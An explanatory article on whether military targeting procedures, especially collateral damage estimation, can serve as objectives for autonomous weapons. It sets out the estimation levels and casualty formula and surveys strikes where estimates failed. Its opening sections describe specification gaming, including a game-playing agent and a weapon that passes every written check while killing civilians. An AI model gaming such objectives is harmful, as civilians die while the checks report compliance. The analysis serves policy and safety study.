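# Can military targeting procedures be turned into objectives for autonomous weapons without specification gaming?

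## What would it mean to give a weapon a targeting procedure as its objective?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking afterwards what the attack did. Modern armed forces do much of this by written procedure. Before striking a building, staff need a stated degree of certainty that it is a legitimate target, such as a weapons store. They predict the harm to civilians by a standard method, and refer the decision to a more senior officer when the predicted harm is high. The procedures exist because the law of armed conflict limits what a commander may attack, and because planners on a deadline can calculate very little from legal words such as "excessive".

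Some weapons now select their own targets, which raises the question of whether a machine could follow military targeting procedures. An engineer would have to express those procedures as a limit, a score, or a set of past decisions to copy. Machine learning researchers have long had trouble with this kind of translation because a system can satisfy the written version of a task while defeating its purpose, a problem they call specification gaming. In a weapon, it would mean strikes that pass every check as written but kill the people the checks are meant to protect.

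### The targeting cell

A targeting cell is the group of analysts, weapons planners, lawyers and commanders who prepare and approve strikes. Details vary between countries and headquarters, but the division of labour is broadly similar. Intelligence analysts propose a target and assemble evidence of what it is from imagery, intercepted communications and reports from people on the ground. They check its location against the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. Weapons planners then choose a weapon, an aimpoint and a time, and someone trained in the method carries out a collateral damage estimation, the standard prediction of civilian harm from a planned strike. A military lawyer reads the file and gives advice. A commander then decides whether to approve the strike, refuse it, send it back for more work or pass it up the chain of command.

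How much of this the cell can do depends on how early it learns of the target. In US doctrine, deliberate targeting covers targets known far enough ahead to plan for. With days or weeks to prepare, analysts can watch a compound to learn when families come and go, and planners can consider a different weapon or delay the strike until the street is empty. Dynamic targeting covers targets found too late for that cycle, such as a rocket launcher that drives out of a barn. The cell then has to answer the same questions in minutes, using whatever aircraft is overhead, and apply the same legal rules with far less information.

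A weapon that selects its own targets fits neither pattern well. People make their decision before launch, as they would for a planned strike, but the weapon may hit something nobody in the targeting cell has ever seen. Either the cell must judge a whole class of possible targets in advance, or the weapon must run some version of the procedure itself.

### Three legal rules

Most of what the cell does serves three rules set out in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. (The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core of these rules as customary law.) Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57) prohibits an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions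 (Article 57) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

All three are duties of people. The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, and a provisional passage in its *Rolling text* (2025) places the obligations "on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". A weapon therefore cannot comply with proportionality in the legal sense. It can at most behave so that the person who launched it has complied.

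### Which weapons count, and which are in use

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The wording follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American policy and under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The definition is broad. As Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out, it requires no artificial intelligence at all, and it takes in missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals, and even landmines. (The directive leaves mines out by a separate clause.)

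The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that on the night of 4 September the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons had agreed on the basic elements of a shared description of autonomous weapons. The version that Lundgren and Wood quote from the experts' 2026 report covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator's intervention. They still find it too broad, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. Under the earlier GGE on LAWS draft, a weapon remains autonomous even when a person has set the parameters of its targets, which is important for encoded procedures. For example, a weapon instructed to attack "any tank in this valley" still selects which tank to attack.

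A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that proposes or ranks targets for people who decide whether to attack. Much of the current activity involves such systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis of the American rules, describes AI in the Iran war as already automating or advising on steps before and after anyone fires a weapon. Critics object to these systems even when a person makes the final decision. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which Amnesty International and Access Now oppose using language models to generate and prioritise targets, citing the systems' speed, scale and unreliable data.

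A weapon's category can become unclear during a mission. Under American policy, semi-autonomous weapons may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether a person or the software selected those targets. The category also depends on what a weapon is permitted to do, not just what it can do. The Altius, a drone made by the American manufacturer Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but operators still make the final decision on each attack.

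Highly autonomous weapons are older than the current debate. The Israeli Harpy, which finds and attacks radar transmitters, dates from the early 1990s. According to a 2021 UN report, the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Just Security, which lists all three weapons, knows of no report that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon of this kind.

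Two cases from Ukraine are more relevant because people died in them. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made public a test from two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with no video link or other connection to a pilot. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy.

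This account comes from one industry figure, and nobody could watch the attack, so the link between the drones and the bodies is inferred. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the coverage, adds that it is unclear how well the machines selected targets compared with human pilots. Tom's Hardware notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous final targeting of people, although officials were discussing with companies whether to relax them.

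The other case is from Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe they were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. Operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators had chosen "a target category, not a victim". The evidence comes from the wreckage, which contained a commercial Nvidia computer and, by one forensic account, no link to an operator. Russia has not acknowledged the incident.

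Use on this scale is still rare. Activists at the Geneva talks in November 2026 spoke of select instances and no widespread rollout, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). As far as public accounts show, neither Ukrainian case involved specification gaming. The quadcopters were instructed to hit whatever they found and apparently did so, while the Russian drone flew into something. No account of either case mentions an onboard civilian-harm estimate or proportionality check that the machine could have gamed, so predictions of how a weapon would behave with such a check rely mostly on evidence from other systems.

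### Objectives, proxies and gaming

The vocabulary for that inference comes from machine learning. An objective is the quantity a machine is built or trained to make as large as possible. A constraint is a condition it must satisfy regardless of the objective. An optimiser is any process that searches among options for the one that scores best. Neural network training is an optimiser, as is a program that compares ten thousand strike plans, and a staff officer under pressure to bring down a number can act as one too.

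Most worthwhile goals cannot be measured directly, so designers use a measurable proxy. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three levels of describing a task. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy the designer writes into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does, which nobody knows until it runs. For a targeting procedure, the ideal specification might be "attack only what the law permits, and spare civilians as far as possible", and the design specification might be "keep the estimated casualties at or below 10".

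Specification gaming happens when a system satisfies the stated objective or constraint in a way that defeats its purpose. In the example that Rudner and Toner use, researchers trained a program to steer a boat in a racing video game and rewarded it for points, which seemed like a reasonable proxy for racing well. Without any malfunction, the program learned to earn the most points by circling endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting the boat on fire and never finishing the race.

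The same thing happens in offices and governments, where it is called Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Targeting procedures are vulnerable to specification gaming because they rely heavily on proxies. They use an estimate of civilian casualties in place of the actual number, and a confidence level in place of the truth about who is in a truck. This is tolerable when people carry out the procedure, partly because the analyst who fills in the form also knows what it is for. If the estimate is low but there are children in the yard, somebody can say so. A machine given only the form has no other information about what the form is for.

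### Three ways to put a procedure into a machine

Designers can build a targeting procedure into a weapon as a hard constraint, as a term in a score, or as human decisions that the machine learns to imitate. An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a program compares three plans for attacking a depot, each with a figure for military value and an estimate of civilian casualties.

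| Plan | Military value | Estimated casualties | Score at weight 2 | Score at weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4 | 52 | 40 |
| B | 90 | 11 | 68 | 35 |
| C | 61 | 10 | 41 | 11 |

With a hard constraint, the program looks for the most valuable plan with an estimate of no more than 10 civilian casualties. This rules out plan B. The program then picks C over A, accepting six more expected casualties for one more point of value, because casualties within the limit don't affect its choice. A human planner would find this choice hard to defend under the rule of precautions, even though it satisfies the constraint. Writing the casualty cutoff as a constraint also changes its meaning. In US practice, the cutoff is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior. As a constraint, it becomes a limit below which nobody needs to review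 the strike.

Including casualties in the score fixes that fault but creates another. The program now multiplies each plan's expected casualties by a weight and subtracts the result from the plan's value. At a weight of 2 it picks B, which has the most expected casualties of the three plans, and at a weight of 5 it picks A, with the switch at about 4.3. Someone has to set this weight, which is an exchange rate between military value and civilian lives, and Additional Protocol I contains no such rate. The score also puts no limit on casualties, so the program can select a plan with any number of deaths if the plan's value is high enough or the program overestimates it.

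Engineers could avoid writing the rule down by training a model to imitate commanders' decisions on past files, in the hope that it picks up judgment that no one can put into a formula. But the model learns to match the record. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon trained on the CVs of people it had hired. Amazon wanted the tool to find strong candidates, but it learned to favor those who resembled earlier hires and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". A model trained on past strike approvals would likewise pick up the habits of the headquarters that produced them, including approvals that investigators later judged to be mistakes, unless someone had corrected the file. It would also miss whatever the file left out. If a commander refused a strike because of something on the video feed that nobody typed in, the file could be identical to one for an approved strike, and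 the model would have no way to learn why the decisions differed.

Working systems are likely to mix all of these. Rudner and Toner note that engineers often run trained models alongside explicit rules. A weapon might use a model trained on labelled images to recognise vehicles, a fixed boundary to limit where it flies and a score to choose among the vehicles it finds. The faults of these methods then combine. For example, the code may set an absolute casualty limit, but if a trained model estimates the casualties, the limit holds only for those the model predicts.

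## How does collateral damage estimation work, level by level?

Applying a casualty limit requires an estimate of casualties. In American targeting cells, trained staff produce the estimate using a written method that they can work through with recent imagery, a set of tables and a calculator. The fullest public account is *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, issued for military users and that later became public.

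Newer versions are restricted. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites one from July 2024 that is open only to users with a military or government address. The school still teaches five levels under nearly the same names, so the framework is still in use, but the thresholds and rules below are from 2015 and some may have changed. Students on the five-day course need a secret clearance and at least 80% on each of two exams. One exam is a set of practical estimates, with a limit of 90 minutes by computer or 105 by calculator. Schools in France, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands use the same material.

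### The five questions

Before any attack, staff have to answer five basic questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
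5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher commander?

Level 1 addresses the first two of these questions, Levels 2 to 4 address the third, and Level 5 produces the number that answers the fourth. The analyst who runs the estimate confirms that someone else has identified the target but does not identify it, even though the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentified targets.

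The fifth question covers both whether the harm would be excessive, which is a legal judgment, and whether to refer the decision upward, which is an administrative one. The instruction repeats only the administrative part when it explains what a Level 5 estimate answers. That part can be answered by arithmetic, but the commander still has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

### The no-strike list

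To answer the second question, staff need to know what is near the target. They begin with the no-strike list, which each regional command keeps for its own area with its commander's approval. Each entry has a location and a code for what the place is used for. The more sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies, refugee camps, prisons, dams and nuclear power plants, and usually forms the core of the list. Homes, markets, stadiums, petrol stations, power lines and grain stores belong to a second category, which is also protected but less sensitive.

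A place on the no-strike list can lose its protection if the enemy puts it to military use, for example by storing weapons in a school, though a hospital must first receive a warning and time to comply. Before a strike, the command has to move the place from the no-strike list to a target list and add a second code for its hostile function. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can make that change. Troops taking fire from the building don't have to wait for it, and neither does a commander who has confirmed intelligence of military use if the target will soon be gone.

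The list has gaps. When there are no planned targets or search areas to guide them, intelligence staff go through a country by size of settlement, starting with the capital and leaving places with fewer than 20,000 people until last. They also have to look for duplicate entries, wrong codes and inaccurate coordinates. After querying the database, analysts therefore search imagery for anything the list has missed, and they may not disregard a building because it is small. They can leave out only structures that are clearly uninhabitable, such as animal pens or buildings without a roof. The imagery should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if a senior commander grants a waiver and nothing suggests that the area has changed.

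### The hazard area and its thresholds

The first four levels mostly repeat one geometric test. An analyst looks up a radius in a table and measures it outward from the aimpoint, or from the edge of the target if the target is large. The zone inside is the hazard area, where the risk to civilians exceeds a set threshold. If it contains no civilians or civilian objects, the result is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. If it contains any, the result is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually make the area smaller.

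The tables are on a classified network, but the instruction describes what goes into each radius. It is the reach of the weapon's most dangerous effect plus an allowance for two errors: the weapon may miss the aimpoint, and the aimpoint may not be exactly where the target is. Engineers express each error as the radius of a circle that contains 90% of cases, then combine the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, hypothetical errors of 3 and 4 metres combine to 5 metres. The published radii are rounded up, which adds a small margin.

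At Levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a probability below 10% of serious wounds, meaning wounds that need treatment at a medical facility. The calculation assumes a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. Even when the estimate is "low", someone just outside the threshold distance could still face a risk of nearly 10%.

Level 4 instead measures damage to buildings, with a threshold of less than 1% fractional structural damage from blast. This change assumes that the weapon will burst inside the target or underground, so that walls or soil absorb most of the fragments, and that civilians will be indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing structure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that nobody has characterised blast debris, although forces in the field have found it to be a significant hazard.

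The instruction also states the Level 4 threshold as a less than 1% *probability* of fractional structural damage. A building that is certain to suffer half a percent of damage would pass under the first wording but fail under this one. Analysts never have to choose between the two because they take the radius from the table.

### How the restrictions grow

Each level allows the attacker less freedom than the one before.

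| Level | What staff check | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian within reach of any conventional US weapon? Does the target have a civilian use, or could it release something dangerous? | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Is anything civilian within the hazard area for guided weapons in general? | Guided weapons of the type analysed |
| 3 | Is anything civilian within the hazard area for one particular warhead and fuze setting? | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius, used as specified |
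| 4 | Would nearby buildings withstand the blast? | The same, normally with a burst inside the target or underground |
| 5 | How many civilian casualties should the commander expect? | The strike as analysed, at times when the estimate is within the cutoff |

Level 1 has eight steps, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff call it the most important and complex part of the method. The analyst confirms the target's identification, outlines it and checks that the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire) allow an attack. The remaining steps concern civilians. A target that serves both military and civilian purposes, as many power stations do, needs a Level 5 casualty estimate even if its neighbours are far away. So does a target that could release a toxic plume. If the toxic hazard is at a nearby site instead, staff first try to keep the weapon's effects away from that site. If they can't,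 a specialist agency models the release.

The analyst also looks for human shields, people whose presence is meant to deter an attack. The analyst counts those the enemy has forced or tricked into being there and those whose status is unknown, but not volunteers, because the instruction treats them as taking part in the fighting.

Level 2 applies only to guided weapons, so analysts skip it if they plan to use unguided bombs or artillery. Staff can measure the radius from the boundary of the whole target, which is useful before anyone has chosen aimpoints. If the result is "high", they can measure again from each aimpoint. The same compound can therefore rate high when measured from its boundary and low when measured from its aimpoints, even if the weapon and surroundings are the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier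 edition, assessed the target's size at this level, but the 2015 text dropped that assessment.

By Level 3, the analyst needs a specific weapon. Delaying the fuze lets a bomb bury itself before it explodes. This contains the fragments and shrinks the hazard area, although the explosion also throws debris out of the crater. The planner also has to make sure the buried bomb will still do what the commander wants. If an outdoor place such as a market or a park lies inside the Level 3 area, the case ends up at Level 5, because Level 4 assumes protection that people in the open don't have.

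Level 4 accounts for how neighbouring buildings are constructed, since some resist blast much better than others. If analysts can't tell what a building is made of, they use average values. When the buildings differ, the instruction lets the analyst choose whether to work from the nearest one, the weakest one, or each separately. Treating the neighbours as weaker can produce a higher casualty estimate at the next level. The analyst must apply one approach consistently and tell the commander about the assumptions. The instruction excludes cluster munitions from Level 4 and strongly discourages unguided bombs and artillery.

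At Level 1 a pilot can use nearly anything the aircraft carries, while at Level 4 the plan may allow only one warhead with one fuze setting and recommend a direction of approach. These restrictions make the strike more likely to fail, and the crew may have to take more risk to carry it out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore present the method as a balance between risks to the mission, to their own forces and to civilians. When a target has several aimpoints, planners assign the whole target the highest result from any of them.

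France uses the same five levels. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), a manual from the French armed forces' doctrine centre, describes its method as "totally interoperable" with the American one. It links each level more explicitly to a rank of decision-maker, with higher levels requiring approval from someone more senior. In the French account, the risk to civilians stays constant from Level 1 to Level 4 at a figure that the defence staff chooses, such as 0.1%, 1% or 10%, because each new restriction offsets the shorter distance. In the American text, the risk rises from the "lowest" probability of harm at Level 1 to a "slightly elevated" risk at Level 4. The two descriptions are probably closer than they sound, because a fixed threshold at the edge of the hazard area can stay the same while the nearest civilians get closer to that edge.

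### Level 5: from distance to casualties

Both manuals treat Level 5 as a different kind of step. Staff reach it when no permitted change of weapon or fuze has cleared the hazard area, or when something about the target requires a casualty estimate. They now accept that civilians are within the area and estimate how many the strike will kill or injure. For each affected building or outdoor place, the formula is:

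**casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor**

Analysts calculate the affected area by multiplying the building's length, width and number of floors by the share of it inside the hazard area. They estimate that share by eye from the imagery and round it to the nearest 5%.

Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. It comes from a regional table with a row for each kind of place, such as a school, a restaurant or a house in a poor district, and columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The figures are meant to represent the standard maximum for each activity, given local habits. Staff can replace them with better information, for instance from watching when people enter and leave a particular building. The table in the public version is blank.

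The casualty factor is the fraction of those people whom the method expects to become casualties. It is 1.0 for people outdoors, for civilians inside a dual-use target, and for people in a building that the inner half of the hazard radius touches. It is 0.25 for people in a building that only the outer half reaches. Because the factor has no values in between, moving the aimpoint by a metre can divide a building's estimate by four.

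Analysts add up the results for all the places affected, include any human shields and any casualties from a modelled toxic release or flood, and round the total up to a whole number. They do this separately for day, night and any special event.

### An invented site

Suppose the target is a weapons store between an office building and a block of flats. The office building measures 50 feet by 40 and has five floors, for a total of 10,000 square feet. The block of flats measures 60 feet by 50 and has six floors, for a total of 18,000 square feet. Half of each building's floor space lies inside the hazard area. Those parts are all in the outer half of the area's radius, so the casualty factor is 0.25 for both buildings.

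| Building | Affected sq ft | People per 1,000 sq ft, day | People per 1,000 sq ft, night | Casualties, day | Casualties, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5,000 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Flats | 9,000 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Total | | | | 29.5, rounded up to 30 | 13.5, rounded up to 14 |

Staff then compare these totals with the casualty cutoff, which the rules of engagement set for the operation. If the cutoff is 15, only the daytime estimate exceeds it. Under the instruction, this is a "low" result with a condition, so the analyst adds "Night attack only". With a cutoff of 30, the strike could go ahead at either time without referral to a higher authority. With a cutoff of 10, both totals would be too high and the result would be "5 High", the only final "high" in the method.

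If the result is "5 High", the Secretary of Defense or the President must decide, unless they have delegated the decision. CICDE also treats the estimate as a way to identify who can decide. According to Defense Daily, US doctrine dropped the cutoff in 2018, so this comparison applies to the method as it stood in 2015.

The meaning of "low" also changes between levels. At Level 1, it means that nobody is in the hazard area. At Level 5, it means that the expected number of casualties is no higher than a cutoff someone has chosen, so an estimate of 45 would be low if the cutoff were 50.

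The total doesn't show who bears the risk. Moving the strike from day to night roughly halves the estimate for the site but triples the estimate for the flats, from 4.5 to 13.5, because the office workers have gone home and the residents are asleep. The formula adds both groups together, and only the sum is compared with the cutoff, so the comparison doesn't reflect this shift. A commander who looks at the worksheet can see it and may think it matters.

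Small changes in the inputs can also change the estimate a lot. If the flats hold seven people per 1,000 square feet at night instead of six, the total is 15.75, which rounds up to 16 and exceeds the cutoff. If the inner half of the radius touches the flats, the factor becomes 1.0 and the night-time estimate rises to 54.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are frank about what the method does not cover. Most of the exclusions could apply to the invented site:

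- **Passers-by.** The method ignores people and vehicles whose presence staff can't predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians on the street between the two buildings. Predictable crowds, for example at a football match or in rush-hour traffic, do count at Level 5.
- **Malfunctions.** It assumes that the weapon and its guidance work as designed. It also makes no allowance for unknown delivery errors, or for an operator who departs from the planned tactics.
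- **Secondary explosions.** If the weapons store blows up, the harm from its contents is not in the estimate, because nobody can measure or predict it consistently.
- **Unusual ground.** The tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil. On flat, open ground the hazard can extend significantly further.

Tank guns, machine guns and most guns and small rockets fired directly from aircraft need no formal estimate, on the grounds that the danger to civilians comes from where the rounds land rather than from the explosive effect of each one. The legal rules still apply to these weapons. The method does not restrict self-defence, and under the instruction, commanders should not hold fire on a lawful target solely because of an estimate.

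These exclusions make it hard to say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it a conservative characterisation of risk, and features such as rounding up and using maximum population densities support that description. But the estimate leaves out passers-by and explosions of stored arms, which can only add to the harm. For the invented site, the estimate of 14 could be too high if half the residents have fled, or far too low if the store is full of rockets.

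Under the instruction, neither analysts nor commanders should treat the figure this rigid process produces as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". Staff must never present a Level 5 result as a precise casualty count. They must tell the commander about the quality of the information and about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the techniques they used to reduce the expected harm. Estimates also go out of date. If analysts have replaced the standard densities with observations of a particular building, the refined estimate is valid only while those observations hold. CICDE gives similar warnings in the French manual, with the sudden arrival of civilians near the target as an example of something that no estimate can take into account.

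### The field version

Certified analysts in an operations centre make formal estimates. In dynamic targeting there is often no time for that, and the people closest to the target usually make the estimate: an air controller on the ground, an artillery observer or the aircrew. They give it verbally, and someone should record it for later review. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase the risk. Commanders who allow it should ensure that the estimate still draws on the standard tables and that at least one person in the approval chain is a certified analyst. Level 4 estimates are normally not allowed in this mode, presumably because judging how a row of buildings would withstand a blast takes time and good imagery.

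Moving targets are harder to assess because the distance that matters is the one at the moment the weapon explodes. A truck in open country when the commander approves the strike may be passing a school when the missile arrives, so staff have to allow for the truck's speed, the weapon's flight time and the delay between approval and launch. The instruction lets them simplify this by drawing the radius around each civilian building along the likely route instead of around the truck. If they are reasonably confident that the truck will be outside all of those circles when the weapon explodes, the estimate is low. The instruction gives no number for reasonable confidence, so staff have to decide how much is enough.

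## How well do the estimates match the harm that follows?

Casualty estimates can be tested by comparing many of them with the casualties that followed. If analysts predicted two casualties for each of 100 strikes and their method was well calibrated, the actual total would be about 200, even if most of the individual estimates were wrong. No such comparison seems to be public for collateral damage estimation. In Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* (2018), Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, and Ryan Goodman wrote that the method had "never been calibrated with real world data".

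Researchers have mostly started with strikes that reportedly killed civilians, or compared the military's count of the dead with someone else's. This work shows fairly well how estimates go wrong, but is much less useful for working out how often they do.

### What the studies counted

One survey started from strikes instead of allegations. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the reporter Azmat Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 airstrikes in one part of northern Iraq, interviewing military officers and witnesses. They concluded that one strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. The survey covers only one area, and it compares its results with official counts made after the strikes, not with the estimates made before them.

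Khan's later review for the New York Times (2021), reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, is much larger. Khan obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged 216 of these allegations credible. The Times visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. At 35 of the credible sites, it located the exact point of impact, found survivors, and checked deaths against certificates, identity papers and hospital records. Where the military could not draw on an earlier ground investigation by journalists or aid groups, Khan found nearly twice as many deaths as the military had acknowledged. A spokesman for US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, replied that official counts may differ from outside ones and can change, but that staff do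 their best in the circumstances.

For the third study, which Congress ordered, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) interviewed more than 80 people and analysed a random sample from over 3,000 military records. Their report from the research organisation RAND, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, examines how the Pentagon assesses harm after a strike but does not test the estimates made beforehand. For Syria in 2019, they compared the Pentagon's count of 21 civilian deaths with a range of 490 to 1,118 from Airwars, a British monitoring group. For Afghanistan, the Pentagon counted 108 and the United Nations 559. Tritten (2022), in *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*, quotes McNerney calling the official figures "far too low" and reports that the Pentagon often doubted outside allegations. Lewis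 and Goodman note, however, that outside counts tend to be too high.

Khan's files are also biased toward estimates that were too low. If analysts expect five casualties and nobody is hurt, there is no allegation and no file, so the archive contains almost no estimates that were too high.

### Where the errors come from

Khan sorted the credible cases by what had gone wrong. The categories overlap because one strike can go wrong in several ways. Strikes on misidentified targets are a separate problem.

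| Source of error | In the military's files | At the sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians present but undetected | A fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases; nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
| People who came into view after launch | Over half of cases; 10% of casualties | No figure |

In the military's most common kind of case, someone walks or drives into view after launch, but these cases account for few of the casualties. Many of the worst errors began with a wrong belief about who was in a building.

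In March 2016, officials planning a strike on a suspected chemical weapons plant in Mosul wrongly assumed that the area would be empty at night. Surveillance video showed ten children playing nearby, but officials classified them as "transient" and concluded that a night attack would spare them. A US Agency for International Development representative objected that parents were unlikely to let their children stray far from home, so the families probably lived there. Officials dismissed the objection, and the strike killed 21 people who had sat down to dinner together.

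War also changes where people sleep. In the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, about 200 villagers spent each night in four houses at the edge of the settlement, as far as possible from the fighting. American forces bombed what they believed were three staging areas with no civilians in them. Khan documented more than 120 deaths, while the military's investigation put the civilian death toll at 7 to 24. The houses held about 50 people each, so a standard density for a rural house would have been far too low even if someone had used it.

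Estimates can also be out of date. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* describes a Dutch strike on a building at the University of Mosul, also in March 2016. American staff had last updated the intelligence and the estimate seven weeks earlier, within the permitted limit, which is still classified. By the time of the strike, the ISIS members who had lived there appeared to have left. Two families were moving out to escape nearby bombing, and the strike killed seven civilians.

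### People the cameras missed

Analysts sometimes looked for civilians but failed to see them. Khan found that some checks of the surrounding area lasted as little as 11 seconds. Overhead cameras also missed people under trees, awnings and market-stall tarpaulins.

On 17 March 2017, an airstrike on two snipers on a building in west Mosul caused the most civilian deaths that the military has acknowledged in any one case in the campaign against ISIS. Iraqi and coalition forces did not know that 137 civilians were sheltering on the lower floors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ISIS Explosives Contributed to 105 Civilian Deaths in March Airstrike*. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Defense Daily reports that staff skipped even an informal estimate of civilian harm because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops and earlier observation suggested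 that few civilians were likely to be there. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would have refused the strike if he had known about the civilians. John Emery, a scholar of drone warfare, disputes that the civilians were so hard to foresee, arguing that the logic of urban fighting made their presence likely.

The bomb killed so many because it set off explosives that ISIS had planted in the building, and the method excludes secondary explosions.

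### Explosions that the method leaves out

The same exclusion had much clearer consequences at Hawija, an Iraqi city where ISIS ran a car-bomb factory. The Netherlands would carry out only strikes expected to cause no civilian casualties. In June 2015, American planners changed the munitions until their model predicted none, and Dutch jets bombed the factory. The planners expected to damage one civilian structure, a shed. But the factory reportedly held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives, and displaced families were squatting in the industrial zone around it. A military investigation estimated up to 70 deaths, while PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, counts at least 85.

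In emails quoted by The Intercept (2022), Central Command's chief of targets called the estimate "perfectly accurate" because the method does not account for secondary explosions, and added that nobody could calculate such effects accurately. The estimate may have followed the procedure correctly, but it was wrong by dozens of deaths. Sarah Yager, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that planners can at least know that explosives are present and roughly how large a blast might be. At the sites Khan visited, at least half of the strikes that caused secondary explosions had hit targets where the military could have predicted them.

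Reworking a plan until the estimate reaches zero also tends to make the final estimate too low. Planners who stop at the first acceptable result will accept a plan when an error lowers its estimate enough, but will keep revising when an error raises it.

The officer approving a planned strike is supposed to weigh the chance of secondary blasts as well as the estimate, but a machine given only the estimate could not do so.

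### Harm that comes later

Collateral damage estimation covers people killed or injured by the strike itself. At Hawija, the explosion also damaged the electricity network, which reduced access to clean drinking water. PAX and its partners interviewed 119 people directly affected by the strike, and at least 108 had lost their source of income. Because all the interviewees were victims, these figures don't give a rate of income loss for the whole city. These accounts also include no figure for later deaths from unsafe water.

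A campaign can do long-term damage even when each strike passes its own check. *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (2022) reports RAND's finding that coalition forces in Raqqa focused intently on the casualty risk of each strike but largely ignored the long-term effect on livelihoods. Governments also disagree about what counts as harm from a strike. In the University of Mosul case, two civilians suffered burns while trying to rescue relatives from the building. The Dutch defence ministry declined to compensate them, partly because it did not consider the burns a direct result of its weapons.

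### Assessing the damage

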